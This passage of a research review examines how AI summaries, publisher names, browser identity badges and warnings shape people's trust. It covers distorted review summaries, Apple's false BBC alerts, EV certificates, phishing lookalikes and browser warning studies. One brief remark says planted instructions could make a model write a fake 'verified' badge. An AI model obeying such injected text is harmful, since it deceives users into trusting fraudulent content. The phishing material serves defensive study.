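Readers could still overlook this notice because it doesn't interrupt them. The AI site could also show a warning when someone tries to copy a command from a shared chat. Most readers wouldn't see this warning, but programmers who often share commands might learn to dismiss it. Attackers could also avoid it by putting the command on another site, as they did in the campaign Sophos investigated, so the AI site would also need to warn readers who follow a link out of a shared chat.

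## Product reviews and news retold by AI

The malware cases can't show how much the AI setting contributed to victims' trust. Researchers have come closer with product reviews and encyclopedia articles by comparing the original content with what an AI presents, but the wording often changed along with the setting. With news, a well-known publisher can also lend credibility to a summary it did not write.

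### Summaries that turned reviews positive

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, by Alessa, Somane and colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2025), tested whether AI summaries of reviews affect what people choose to buy. The researchers recruited 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews, according to the university's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The summaries also raised the price participants were willing to pay by 4.5%.

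According to the paper's abstract, people are 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary. The difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 60%.

However, the summaries were atypical. Alessa and colleagues told a reviewer that they had used cases in which the model turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. One group therefore read praise, while the other read a lukewarm or critical review. Most people would prefer the praised product even if they didn't know that an AI had written the text. The experiment gives good evidence that a distorted summary can change decisions, which is what the team wanted to know, but the 32 points don't measure trust transfer.

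To separate the two effects, the study would need a third group that read the same positive text presented as an ordinary customer's review. If that group also chose the product 84% of the time, having the assistant as the source would have added nothing. The reviewer noted that the paper also lacked a comparison with human-written summaries, and the team agreed that it could not say whether AI summaries distort reviews more.

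The team reports a chi-squared value of 78 for the difference in purchases. In a comparison of two percentages, that value cannot exceed the number of choices, so the 70 participants must have made more than one choice each. A simple chi-squared test treats every choice as independent, so when the same person makes several, the result looks more certain than it is. The difference is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much, and the team analysed the prices with a model suited to repeated answers.

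### How often summaries change the tone

Alessa's team also measured how often models change a text's tone. In the published paper, the average across all models was 26.42% of cases. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the changes for 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics.

| Model | Any change of tone | Neutral or negative to positive | Positive to neutral |
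|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.5% | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.9% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-Instruct | 34.5% | 3.8% | 21.2% |

The purchase experiment used the kind of change in the third column, which affected about one summary in 25. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points, the average increase across all summaries would be 1.3 points. The more common shift from positive to neutral would lower purchases. All four models are old or small, so current assistants may behave differently.

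Some of the changes may not be distortions. The team used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify each text as positive, neutral or negative, and its classifications matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time. In one example, a customer called a tablet fun and useful but listed several faults. GPT-3.5's summary kept a little of the praise and most of the complaints, and the classifier rated the review neutral and the summary negative. The negative summary seems fair, because the review ends with the customer returning the tablet.

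Summaries of many reviews may differ from summaries of a single review. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) found that AI summaries of reviews for 905 hotels on TripAdvisor were more positive than the reviews themselves. In a response, *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) called the result striking but cautioned that it came from one dataset and one summarisation model. A hotel would benefit from the positive bias whether or not guests trusted AI.

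### When shoppers see both

Online shops often show an AI summary on the same page as the reviews, so researchers can compare their influence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read the product description, then saw an Amazon-style AI summary and some user reviews, one at a time, in either order. After each stage, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it. The team also rewrote real summaries to reverse their tone, so the summary and the reviews sometimes disagreed.

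When an AI summary conflicted with the reviews, people sided with the reviews, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had predicted before the study. The order mattered most, because whatever people read first anchored their opinion. A summary had more influence when it came before the reviews, but reviews had a similar influence in either position and could displace an opinion people had formed from a summary.

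This is some evidence against the idea that people automatically give an AI's version more weight. But everyone in the experiment saw both versions, whereas a hurried shopper may read only the summary, and then the reviews can't correct it if it's misleading.

Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. They consistently said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes affected their ratings more. A survey asking shoppers how much they rely on AI summaries would probably underestimate the summaries' effect.

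The comparison still doesn't isolate trust in the AI, because a summary and a set of reviews differ in length, style and detail. Readers may have preferred the reviews because they contained first-hand experience, or because several reviewers agreed. A better test would keep the words the same and change only the stated source.

### The same words in different settings

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, came close to doing this. They showed 606 people four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Each person saw all four in one of three layouts: ChatGPT's interface, Wikipedia's, or plain text. Two of the texts came from Wikipedia and two from ChatGPT, so some people read Wikipedia's words as if ChatGPT had produced them, while others read the same words on what looked like a Wikipedia page.

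Participants rated each text on 11 adjectives, such as "accurate" and "honest", from 1 to 5. The layout made no detectable difference. The median score for trustworthiness was 4.25 in all three groups, and the scores for competence ranged from 4.25 to 4.33. Reading times and comprehension were also similar. The team had calculated that it needed between 403 and 480 people to detect a small effect, so it would probably have detected a large one.

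This is the most direct evidence against trust transfer from an assistant. ChatGPT's interface didn't raise ratings above those for Wikipedia or for plain text with no visible source. The plain-text comparison strengthens the evidence because Wikipedia is well known, and the interface might have had little credibility to add to it.

There are several reasons not to apply the result to phishing or malware:

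- The texts were accurate and uncontroversial, and people rated them highly everywhere, which left little room for an interface to raise the scores.
- Nobody had to decide whether to call a number, open a link or run a command.
- None of the texts was fraudulent, so the study could not measure discrimination.
- The study took place in July 2023, when 174 of the participants had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT or did not know of any.

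The comprehension questions also checked whether people had read the text, not whether they had noticed the layout. If many of them ignored the layout, the result would show that the interface had little effect in a survey, but not how people respond when they choose to ask ChatGPT something.

Other experiments keep the wording the same but change the stated author, as *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) does with policy messages. Authorship differs slightly from relay, since an assistant can pass on words it didn't write.

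*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports an experiment that recorded what shoppers did on a car-sales site in Asia. The researchers randomly assigned 152,634 users to see different review summaries or none. Some saw an unlabelled summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses, while others saw the same kind of summary labelled "AI-Generated". The label raised the rate of requests for a dealer appointment from 2.51% to 2.97%, but roughly halved the purchase rate, from 0.10% to 0.05%.

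Choi and colleagues suggest that people assume an AI has processed many reviews, so they take both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously. The strengths would encourage them to visit a dealer, while the weaknesses would discourage them from spending about $62,000. If this is right, the AI label made the relayed content more credible but did not always make people more willing to buy. The explanation is speculative, though, and the halving of purchases is based on only 70 in one group and 38 in the other. The pattern also changed when the summary listed only strengths, and the AI label then reduced appointments. Holtz warned that with so many groups to compare, some differences could appear by chance.

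None of these studies cleanly tests trust transfer. A clean test would keep the passage the same, take it from an unfamiliar source, and record whether people acted on the advice, both when it was sound and when it was fraudulent. Until someone runs that test, we won't know how large the effect is in cases like ChatGPhish. Huschens and colleagues' result is reason to doubt that it is large for accurate text on familiar subjects.

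### False news alerts under the BBC's name

A news organisation's name gives a summary much more credibility than an unknown reviewer's does. In December 2024, an iPhone alert attributed to BBC News falsely stated that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Police had recently arrested Mangione on suspicion of killing the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare. The BBC had not reported that he shot himself.

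The words came from Apple Intelligence, the AI features built into Apple's devices. One feature condenses several notifications from an app into a single summary, and it had combined three BBC headlines. As 9to5Mac explained, users could tap the summary to see the original notifications. Checking it therefore took very little time or effort. But people tap on a headline when they want to know more, and a reader who believed the alert had no particular reason to check it.

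heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence* notes that a small icon at the start of the alert's text marked it as an AI summary. The icon was a passive provenance cue, and readers also saw the BBC's name, so someone who didn't know what the icon meant would reasonably assume that the BBC had written the alert.

The BBC's name was accurate in one sense, because the BBC had supplied the headlines. But an origin label on a direct quotation identifies whoever chose the words, while on a summary it identifies whoever supplied the material, and readers can easily confuse the two. A label such as "Apple's summary of BBC News alerts" would name both parties, though it would take up much of the space on a phone's lock screen.

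Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, urged Apple to turn the feature off, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). Later false alerts named the winner of the World Darts Championship too early and claimed that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, TechYes reported. The BBC complained that the summaries sometimes completely contradicted its journalism. In response, Apple promised an update that would make it clearer when text was a summary.

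In January 2025, Apple went further in a test version of its next update. According to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025), Apple paused summaries for news apps and put the remaining ones in italics to distinguish them from ordinary notifications. It also added a warning about possible errors to the screen where users turn the feature on, and let them turn off summaries for an individual app from the lock screen.

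Italics are easier to see than a small icon, but users would have to learn that italics on a lock screen mean an AI has rewritten the text, because writers use them for titles, emphasis and foreign words. The warning in the settings is explicit, but users see it when they turn the feature on, which may be months before a false alert arrives.

It is unclear whether the italics helped anyone recognise a summary. Apple introduced them in the same update that paused news summaries, so a later drop in false headlines would not show whether the italics worked. The pause was the more dependable remedy because it protected even people who would not have noticed the italics, but users also lost the convenience of accurate news summaries.

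### Who gets the blame

The BBC's objection was partly about its own reputation, since readers who discovered the error might blame the BBC. A later survey suggests this concern was justified. In May 2025, the polling company Ipsos questioned 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75 online for *Trusted News*, its study with the BBC. Just over a third said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. When asked about errors in AI news summaries, 35% said the news source should be held responsible.

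The two figures are close, but they come from different questions and may not describe the same people. Those who held the news source responsible may also have blamed the AI company. BBC and Ipsos conclude that people blame news providers as well as AI developers, even when the assistant caused the mistake.

Some people may blame the source because they assume that the assistant repeated the article accurately and the error was in the original. Others may think that a publisher should police how its work appears elsewhere, or may not have thought about the difference between the article and the assistant's version. Only the first group is clearly mistaken about where the words came from, and a better label would be most likely to help them.

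The answers also describe what people think should happen, which may differ from what they do after reading a false summary. Many respondents may have had little relevant experience. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025) found in surveys across six countries, including the UK, that only 6% of people used AI to get news, although many more saw AI answers in search results. As a publisher, the BBC has an interest in the subject, so an experiment that showed people a specific error and then measured their trust in the outlet would be more convincing.

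Still, the survey and the Apple case suggest that a publisher's name can make an AI summary more credible, and that people partly blame the publisher when the summary is wrong. The first effect fits the Penn State finding that a trusted news source improved the image of the portal displaying it. An assistant that names its sources prominently may therefore gain credibility from them while putting their reputations at risk when it makes mistakes.

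Sundar and Nass's finding that people treat the computer as the source may apply less here, because Apple's alert carried the name of a news organisation that British readers already knew.

### When a person shares the article

One experiment on news shared by people, rather than by AI assistants, separated the sharer's influence from the publisher's. For *Who Shared It?* (2017), the Media Insight Project surveyed 1,489 American adults in November and December 2016 and showed them a post about diabetes on a site that resembled Facebook. For half of them, the article came from the Associated Press, a major news agency, and for the other half, it came from DailyNewsReview.com, which the researchers had invented.

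The researchers also varied who had shared the article. Participants had earlier said which public figures they trusted, from a list that included Oprah Winfrey and the television doctor Dr. Oz. Half saw a post from someone they trusted, and half saw one from someone they didn't. The researchers varied the sharer and the publisher separately, so they could compare the two effects.

Who shared the article affected whether people believed it more than whether it came from the Associated Press or an invented site, which made little difference. Half of those who saw it shared by someone they trusted said it got its facts right, compared with 35% of those who saw it shared by someone they distrusted, according to Quartz. People were also more willing to share the article when they trusted the person who had posted it.

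The 15-point gap is larger than the effect of a trusted sharer alone. It compares someone people trust with someone they actively distrust, and part of it may come from the distrusted figure making a sound article look worse. A group who saw the article with no sharer would have made it possible to separate the two effects. Most people who use an AI assistant have chosen to, so a comparison with no sharer would be more relevant to them than one with a distrusted celebrity.

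People also seem to misjudge how much a sharer influences them, much as Wang's shoppers underestimated the influence of AI summaries. In an earlier Media Insight Project survey, described by the American Press Institute, 66% of people who got news from Facebook said their trust in the original source had a large effect on whether they trusted the content, and 48% said the same about the person who shared it. The experiment found that the sharer mattered more than the original source, although it used a single health article and a different group of people.

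The precedent makes trust transfer from an assistant more plausible, especially when the original source is unfamiliar. But a celebrity who shares an article publicly endorses it and leaves its text unchanged, whereas an assistant rewrites the text and may be summarising it only because the user asked. Readers who treat such a summary as a recommendation are assuming an endorsement that the assistant didn't give. Facebook users could see the names of both the sharer and the publisher, yet the publisher's name had little effect. Adding the name of an unfamiliar website to an AI summary may therefore not make readers much more careful unless they have some reason to care who runs the site.

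## The company name in the browser's address bar

People who read the shared chats and AI summaries described so far had few reliable signs of who had written the text. Browser makers spent more than a decade trying to give web users such a sign. From the late 2000s, desktop browsers showed the verified legal name of a site's owner beside its address, in an area reserved for the browser. By the end of 2019, the main browsers had stopped, partly because a very large experiment suggested that hardly anyone relied on the name.

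### What the name was supposed to do

A website's certificate lets a browser open an encrypted (HTTPS) connection to the domain in the address bar. Companies called certificate authorities issue them. For an ordinary certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, which can take minutes and cost nothing. An *Extended Validation (EV) certificate* ties the domain to a legal entity that the authority has checked. According to *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse* (Saltaformaggio and Konte, 2019), the authority looks the organisation up in a government register, confirms its address and telephone number, and calls the applicant. These checks can take weeks.

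The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for EV certificates. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Web's Identity Crisis* that the Forum mainly wanted browsers to show people which legal business they were dealing with, and that fighting phishing was a secondary aim.

Suppose a fraudster copies PayPal's login page onto a domain one letter different from PayPal's. The fraudster can get an ordinary certificate, and with it the browser's padlock, but no authority should issue them an EV certificate in PayPal's name. The missing company name could warn a visitor, but only if they remembered that the real site showed one, noticed its absence, and treated this as a reason to leave.

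Browsers differed in how they showed the company name, so a missing name was hard to interpret. Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green and added the owner's name. Carleton University's *Recent and Continuous Changes* (2017) reports that Chrome used a green bar until October 2016, then switched to green text without telling users. *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2016) compared browsers and found that some mobile ones, including Chrome for Android, showed no EV information. Someone who moved from a laptop to a phone could therefore find the name missing on their real bank's site.

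### Laboratory studies

In September 2006, Jackson, Simon and colleagues ran an early test of the Extended Validation (EV) display, published in 2007 as *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*. They asked 27 people to explore the real sites of PayPal and a bank, then judge whether each of 12 pages was genuine. One group saw the EV display and read Internet Explorer's help file about it, another saw the display with no explanation, and a control group never saw it.

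Some of the fraudulent pages had lookalike addresses, such as bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. Others used a *picture-in-picture attack*, in which a web page displays a fake browser window inside itself. The fake window had its own address bar and a padlock that opened false certificate details. Users could drag it, but not beyond the edge of the real page.

The EV display did not help people detect either attack. Participants accepted the fake windows as genuine 63% of the time, and lookalike addresses 48% of the time when the browser showed no warning. Only three people rejected all the fake windows. Two had tried a browser feature that the imitation lacked, and the third distrusted every popup.

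People who had read the help file were more likely than the control group to accept the fake windows. The file also described Internet Explorer's phishing filter, and several readers took this to mean that every phishing page would trigger a warning. When they saw no warning, they assumed the page was safe.

The study averaged nine people per group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. But all the participants knew they were looking for fakes, so they were probably more alert than usual. Staikos (2007) quotes an exchange in which Phillip Hallam-Baker of VeriSign, which sold certificates at the time, objected that the result counted against Internet Explorer's display, not against EV certificates.

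*Exploring User Reactions to New Browser Cues for Extended Validation Certificates* (Sobey, Biddle and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a more prominent display would work better in Firefox. The team tracked the eyes of 28 people as they looked up prices on mock shopping sites. A test version of Firefox 3 had a small area beside the address that users could click to see who owned the site, but nobody noticed it. The team also designed a larger white button with one, two or three green lights, depending on how thoroughly an authority had checked the site. Fifteen people noticed this button, but only three used it to decide how willing they would be to buy, and nobody clicked it.

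The eye tracker showed that this was because participants spent little of their time looking at the browser's frame: about 9% for those who looked at any security sign and 3.5% for the others. Several people looked for security logos and statements inside the page, where a fraudster can write anything. Most of the 28 participants did not normally use Firefox, so some might have learned to look for the button with practice.

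These participants had little at stake. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 customers of one bank to do routine online banking, some with invented accounts and some with their own. When the researchers removed the padlock and other signs of HTTPS, all 63 people whose behaviour they could confirm still entered their passwords.

The team then removed a picture that each customer had chosen for the bank to show at login. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to enter a password without it, yet 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts entered one anyway. This is stronger evidence than the EV studies because these customers had chosen the sign themselves and had been told to check for it. However, the team put a notice in the picture's place saying that the feature was under maintenance. Some people may have noticed the change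 and accepted the excuse, as they might in a real attack.

People using their own accounts were more careful overall than those playing a role, mainly because more of them stopped at the last test, a full-page active warning. Laboratory studies with invented accounts may therefore underestimate how careful people are.

### The Chrome experiment

Thompson and colleagues, who all worked at Google, studied people using their own browsers in their everyday browsing. From 15 to 28 January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from a random 1% of users and kept showing it to another 1%. Each group had millions of users. The users who couldn't see the name still saw the padlock.

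All the sites were genuine, so the team wasn't measuring how many people fell for fake ones. But a genuine page without its company name in the address bar looks much like a perfect copy at a lookalike address. If people relied on the name, those who no longer saw it should have become more cautious.

| What users did on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
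|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form, as a share of page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% | −0.30 to +0.37 |
| Accepted Chrome's offer to fill in card details | 55.52% | 55.91% | −1.21 to +1.99 |
| Started a download, as a share of page visits | 3.77% | 3.44% | −1.05 to +0.38 |
| Left by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.15 to +0.03 |
| Opened the site's details panel, as a share of page visits | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.24 to −0.22 |

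The result for forms is precise. At the low end of the interval, hiding the name would have stopped about one in 145 of the forms that people would otherwise have submitted. The result for card details is less precise, but the largest fall in its interval is still only about one in 46. The result for downloads is much weaker evidence, because its interval includes a fall of more than a quarter. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people hand over information than about whether they install software.

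The only clear difference was in how often people clicked the security sign beside the address to open the details panel. People who could see the company name opened it about 12 times as often. But they did little once it was open, and hiding the name barely changed how often people used the panel's functions. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people were either curious about the name or clicked it by accident, since it was a larger target than the padlock. An AI company that measured only clicks on a new badge could mistake a similar rise in clicks for success.

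The team also compared three measures on each of the 20 most-visited EV sites. Six of these 60 comparisons showed a difference at the usual statistical threshold, when chance alone would produce about three. Only one remained after a correction for the number of tests. On that site, people who saw no company name averaged 14.31 page visits, compared with 18.57 for people who saw one.

Visits to this site fell by nearly a quarter, which would matter if hiding the name had caused it. But the team could not adjust the counts for how much each person browsed overall. Four other sites also had fewer visits, so the group may have happened to browse slightly less. The paper doesn't name the sites, so readers can't check whether people had a particular reason to look for the name on this one.

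The experiment also differed from a real attack. Chrome hid the name on every EV site at once, so anyone who noticed might have concluded that Google had redesigned the browser. In a real attack, the name would be missing from one site but present on others, which should look more suspicious. The team also acknowledges that some people may have protected themselves in ways Chrome did not record, such as using a throwaway password. They add that on a fake site with an obviously wrong address, a missing name might have helped by prompting people to read the address.

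Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that the name did little to help people tell genuine sites from fraudulent ones. If people submit forms just as often when the name is missing, its absence can't be what stops them on a convincing copy.

### What people looked at instead

Thompson and colleagues surveyed people to find out what they relied on. They showed a screenshot of PayPal's login page to 592 Americans and one of HSBC's to 650 Britons. The team varied the country code that browsers displayed beside the company name, so some people saw an American company apparently registered in Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in.

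When the team asked for reasons, no more than 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group mentioned something odd about the country code. One person wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." At most 2% of those who explained their answers mentioned the EV display. Americans most often said they knew the site, and Britons most often mentioned the padlock or another sign of HTTPS. Others liked the page's simplicity or design, and one liked its "comfortable amount of white space".

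A second survey, of 595 people, compared two Safari designs. The older one replaced the address with the verified company name, while the newer one showed the domain in green. Respondents were similarly comfortable with both, but among Americans who gave reasons, 13% of those who saw only the company name complained that they couldn't see the address, compared with 4% of those who saw the domain.

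People can see an address without being able to interpret it, however. In a third survey, 1,180 Americans saw a copy of Google's login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. The last part of the domain determines who controls it, so this address belonged to TinyURL, a link-shortening service. When the team asked them to identify the site, 85% said Google and 13% correctly used the address. The team tried seven ways of displaying the address, several of which emphasised the real domain, but none significantly changed how comfortable people felt about logging in.

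The 85% figure probably overstates how many people missed the problem, since some may have named the site the page resembled. When the team later asked people to explain how comfortable they felt, between 23% and 33% of those who answered, depending on the design, said the address looked odd. Others read the address and drew the wrong conclusion. One felt very comfortable "because the URL looks like a Google page should."

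These were screenshots, and nobody had to type in a password. But the answers fit Sobey's eye-tracking finding that people judge a website mostly by the page itself, which a phisher can copy exactly.

### Real certificates with misleading names

The studies so far concern whether people notice the name and respond to it. Even a careful reader could misunderstand the name. EV rules require the certificate authority to confirm that a company exists and owns the domain, but not that it is honest.

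In 2017, James Burton, a British security researcher, registered a company called "Identity Verified" for less than £40. In *First part of phishing with EV*, Burton describes adding a mobile number to a business directory that certificate authorities used for their checks, then applying for an EV certificate. Symantec issued a free trial certificate after about a day. Burton put copies of Google's and PayPal's pages on the site, and Safari showed "Identity Verified" in place of the address. Comodo, another authority, refused the application.

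Ian Carroll exploited a different weakness. American states keep separate company registers, so two companies in different states can have the same name. According to Willison's *12th December 2017* (2017), Carroll paid $100 to register "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and $77 for the certificate. The well-known payments company Stripe is registered in another state. Safari again showed only the company name, so a fraudster would not have needed a convincing domain.

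Comodo's certificate business, which later became Sectigo, revoked a certificate for Carroll's company in March 2018. It apologised in *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) and called the revocation a mistake, because Carroll had not tried to deceive anyone with the certificate. On this view, both companies were entitled to appear in the address bar as Stripe.

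An honest company's name could also confuse users. Thompson and colleagues give the example of the personal finance site mint.com, whose certificate named Intuit Inc. A user who didn't know that Intuit owned Mint might have taken the correct name as a sign of fraud.

### The certificate industry's defence

Kirk Hall, who worked for the certificate seller Entrust Datacard, argued that Burton's certificate had done its job (Hall 2017, *Obtaining an EV cert for phishing*). He said that anyone harmed by the site could find its owner through the British company register, which would have been impossible with an ordinary certificate. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert, another seller, replied to Burton in the same discussion that many honest businesses might have such a name, including one that checked identities for dating sites.

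Hall's argument is about accountability, which doesn't depend on users noticing anything. A fraudster who has to reveal a legal identity may choose an easier method, and if not, the police have somewhere to start. But this protects people only if the identity is real, and Burton pointed out that criminals can buy stolen identity documents. Accountability also doesn't help someone decide whether to enter a password.

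Saltaformaggio and Konte, at Georgia Tech, looked for evidence that criminals avoid EV certificates. They checked about 2.6 million domains that had EV certificates against blacklists, records of malware traffic and posts on criminal forums. Only 382 matched, and some of those probably belonged to victims, since one was a Bank of Montreal site that criminals had apparently targeted.

The paper concludes that fewer than 0.013% of EV domains have such links, but its count gives 0.0147%. The statistical test also appears to have a sign reversed. The rate is tiny either way, but the researchers did not calculate it for domains with ordinary certificates, so the paper doesn't show how much safer EV sites were. Sectigo sponsored the research.

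The finding suggests that a visitor who saw a company name could usually trust the site. It doesn't show that visitors looked for the name or became suspicious when it was missing. In *What's in a Name?* (Coclin, 2019), DigiCert advised consumers to check the address bar for both the company name and the correct address.

In *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong*, Hunt objects that many of the largest sites, including Amazon and eBay, had no EV certificate. Anyone who refused to use sites without a company name in the address bar would have had to stop shopping there. Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, gave up its EV certificates, and Hunt doubts that any customer left because of it. If people often see genuine sites without a name, they have good reason to ignore its absence.

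Sectigo's *Extended Validation SSL's Role in Combatting Phishing* compares EV certificates to seat belts, which are worth having even though people still die in cars. The comparison would be fair if there were evidence that the company name prevented some phishing. The Chrome experiment found almost no sign of this in people's behavior.

### Why browsers removed the name and the padlock

In August 2019, Google announced that Chrome 77 would move the company name from the address bar to the details panel (O'Brien, 2019, *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*). Mozilla planned the same change for Firefox 70 and noted that Safari and Edge no longer showed the name (Hofmann, 2019, *Intent to Ship*). Chrome 77 was due on 10 September and Firefox 70 on 22 October (Computerworld, *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*). The certificates themselves did not change,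 as Entrust (2019) stressed to customers.

Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* gives several reasons for moving the company name out of the address bar. The name did not seem to make users act more safely, took up space, and could be confusing. It also conflicted with Google's plan to treat secure connections as normal instead of highlighting them. Google therefore had its own reasons to want the name removed, just as certificate sellers had reasons to want it kept. The developers acknowledged that no single study proved the display useless or impossible to improve, but they considered the evidence as a whole strong enough to justify the move.

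The padlock lasted longer but had a similar problem. It shows that outsiders can't read or change what passes between the browser and the site. It has never shown that the site is honest, but when HTTPS was rare and certificates were hard to get, few phishing sites had them. As certificates became cheap and automatic, fraudsters got them too. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022), a talk on how people understand the padlock, cited an estimate that 82.7% of phishing attacks used certificates.

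Chrome removed the company name in stages. In 2018, Google dropped the word "Secure" from beside the padlock and made warnings about unencrypted pages more prominent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chrome To Remove 'Secure' Label For HTTPS Websites*. In slides about their study, Thompson and colleagues illustrated the difference between marking safe sites and warning about unsafe ones with a car's dashboard, which has a "check engine" light but no "engine OK" light.

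Chrome 117 replaced the padlock with a settings icon in September 2023. Google said that only 11% of users understood what the padlock meant (Winaero's *Google Chrome replaces the “Lock” icon in the address bar* (2023)). TechSpot (2023) reported that Chrome still alerts people to insecure connections and that it removed the padlock on iPhones without replacing it.

### A "verified" badge in a chat

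An AI company could put a "verified" badge beside links, phone numbers or passages from organisations it had checked. In the earlier example of a tax refund, only the tax authority's real helpline would have a badge. But a reader who saw only the swindler's number would have to notice that the badge was missing. The bank customers in Schechter's study mostly carried on when a picture they had chosen themselves was missing, so there is little reason to expect readers to notice a missing badge.

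Assistants also draw on far more sources than any company could check. Most of the reliable pages would have no badge, just as Amazon had no company name in the address bar, and readers would soon learn that a missing badge meant nothing. A badge would be more useful in a narrow area where the company could check nearly every genuine source, such as banks' phone numbers. The assistant could then leave out unverified numbers, which would protect even people who had never heard of the badge.

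The word "verified" would cause a separate problem, because readers might assume the company had checked the advice when it had checked only who owns the website. Burton's certificate shows how a swindler could exploit this by passing a real identity check under a reassuring name. An origin label naming the publisher is a narrower claim, but the examples of Intuit and the two Stripes show that even an accurate name can mislead.

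An important weakness in the comparison with browsers is that the browser showed the company name in an area reserved for its own use, whereas a planted instruction could get a model to write a fake badge inside an answer. Many readers would not know that the app draws its real badges differently. Picture-in-picture attacks fooled people even though the real address bar was visible above the fake one.

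Hunt quotes Baymard Institute research on security seals, the small logos that shops put on payment pages. A seal the researchers invented did significantly better than those of every established certificate seller except Norton. If readers respond to AI badges in the same way, an attacker wouldn't need to copy a real badge accurately.

A badge beside a phone number might also attract more attention than the company name did, since Sobey's participants spent more than 90% of their time looking at the page. The browser studies may therefore underestimate how often people would notice a badge. More attention would help only if the app could stop others from imitating the badge, because people would notice the imitations too.

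The browser surveys also used PayPal, HSBC and Google, and many people felt safe because they already knew the company. Assistants often relay pages the reader has never heard of. A verified name might matter more there, because the reader knows less about the source, or it might mean nothing to them. An AI company could find out by repeating Chrome's experiment with its own badge, hiding it from a random group of users and comparing their behavior with that of other users. The test would also need harmless imitations of fraudulent content, which Chrome's experiment lacked.

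## Browser warnings and warning fatigue

Browsers also interrupt people with warnings about dangerous sites. Hiding the company name in Chrome barely changed people's behavior. By contrast, some of these warnings turn back more than nine in ten of the people who see them, though others have almost no effect.

### Interrupting the task

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, compared active and passive phishing warnings. They told 60 people in Pittsburgh that the study was about online shopping and had them buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, participants checked their email and found a fake message, apparently from the shop, saying they had to follow a link or lose the order. The link led to an imitation login page.

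The warning depended on the browser. Firefox 2 dimmed the page and put a box over it with options to leave or continue. Internet Explorer 7 had two warnings. One filled the screen and recommended closing the page. The other, for sites the browser only suspected, was a small popup with no recommendation or choices. A control group used older browsers and saw no warning.

| Warning | People | Followed a phishing link | Entered their details |
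|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning worked no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user was already typing, the next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten people missed it at least once. Those who read it understood that it had something to do with security but didn't know how to respond.

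Internet Explorer's full-screen warning protected some people who never read it. Two participants closed the window immediately, went back to the email and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times before giving up, and both thought the sites were broken. Egelman and colleagues call this failing safely, which means that people who ignore the text and do the obvious thing still end up safe.

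Nine others clicked past the same warning. Half of that group said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar page for expired website certificates, which are usually a less serious problem, and people had learned to dismiss it. "Oh, I always ignore those," one participant said. Participants used the browser they already had at home, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they reported similar amounts of internet use.

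The warnings also made some people look at cues they would normally have ignored. Eleven Firefox users checked the address or the email after the warning appeared, and all of them left the site. But four Internet Explorer users checked and felt reassured, including one who thought the Amazon lookalike had "a genuine address".

Every flagged site in this study was fraudulent, so no warning could have wrongly deterred someone from a genuine site. The results therefore don't show that participants could tell fraudulent sites from genuine ones.

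### Warnings that are often wrong

Browsers show a certificate warning when they can't verify a site's certificate, and false alarms are common. The browser usually can't determine whether an attacker is intercepting the connection or the site's owner has let the certificate expire.

For *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) surveyed 409 people about certificate warnings, and fewer than half said they would continue to the site. Then, in a laboratory, they asked 100 people to look up information on their bank's site and a university library's site, and a certificate warning appeared on each.

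| Browser | Continued to the bank | Continued to the library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |

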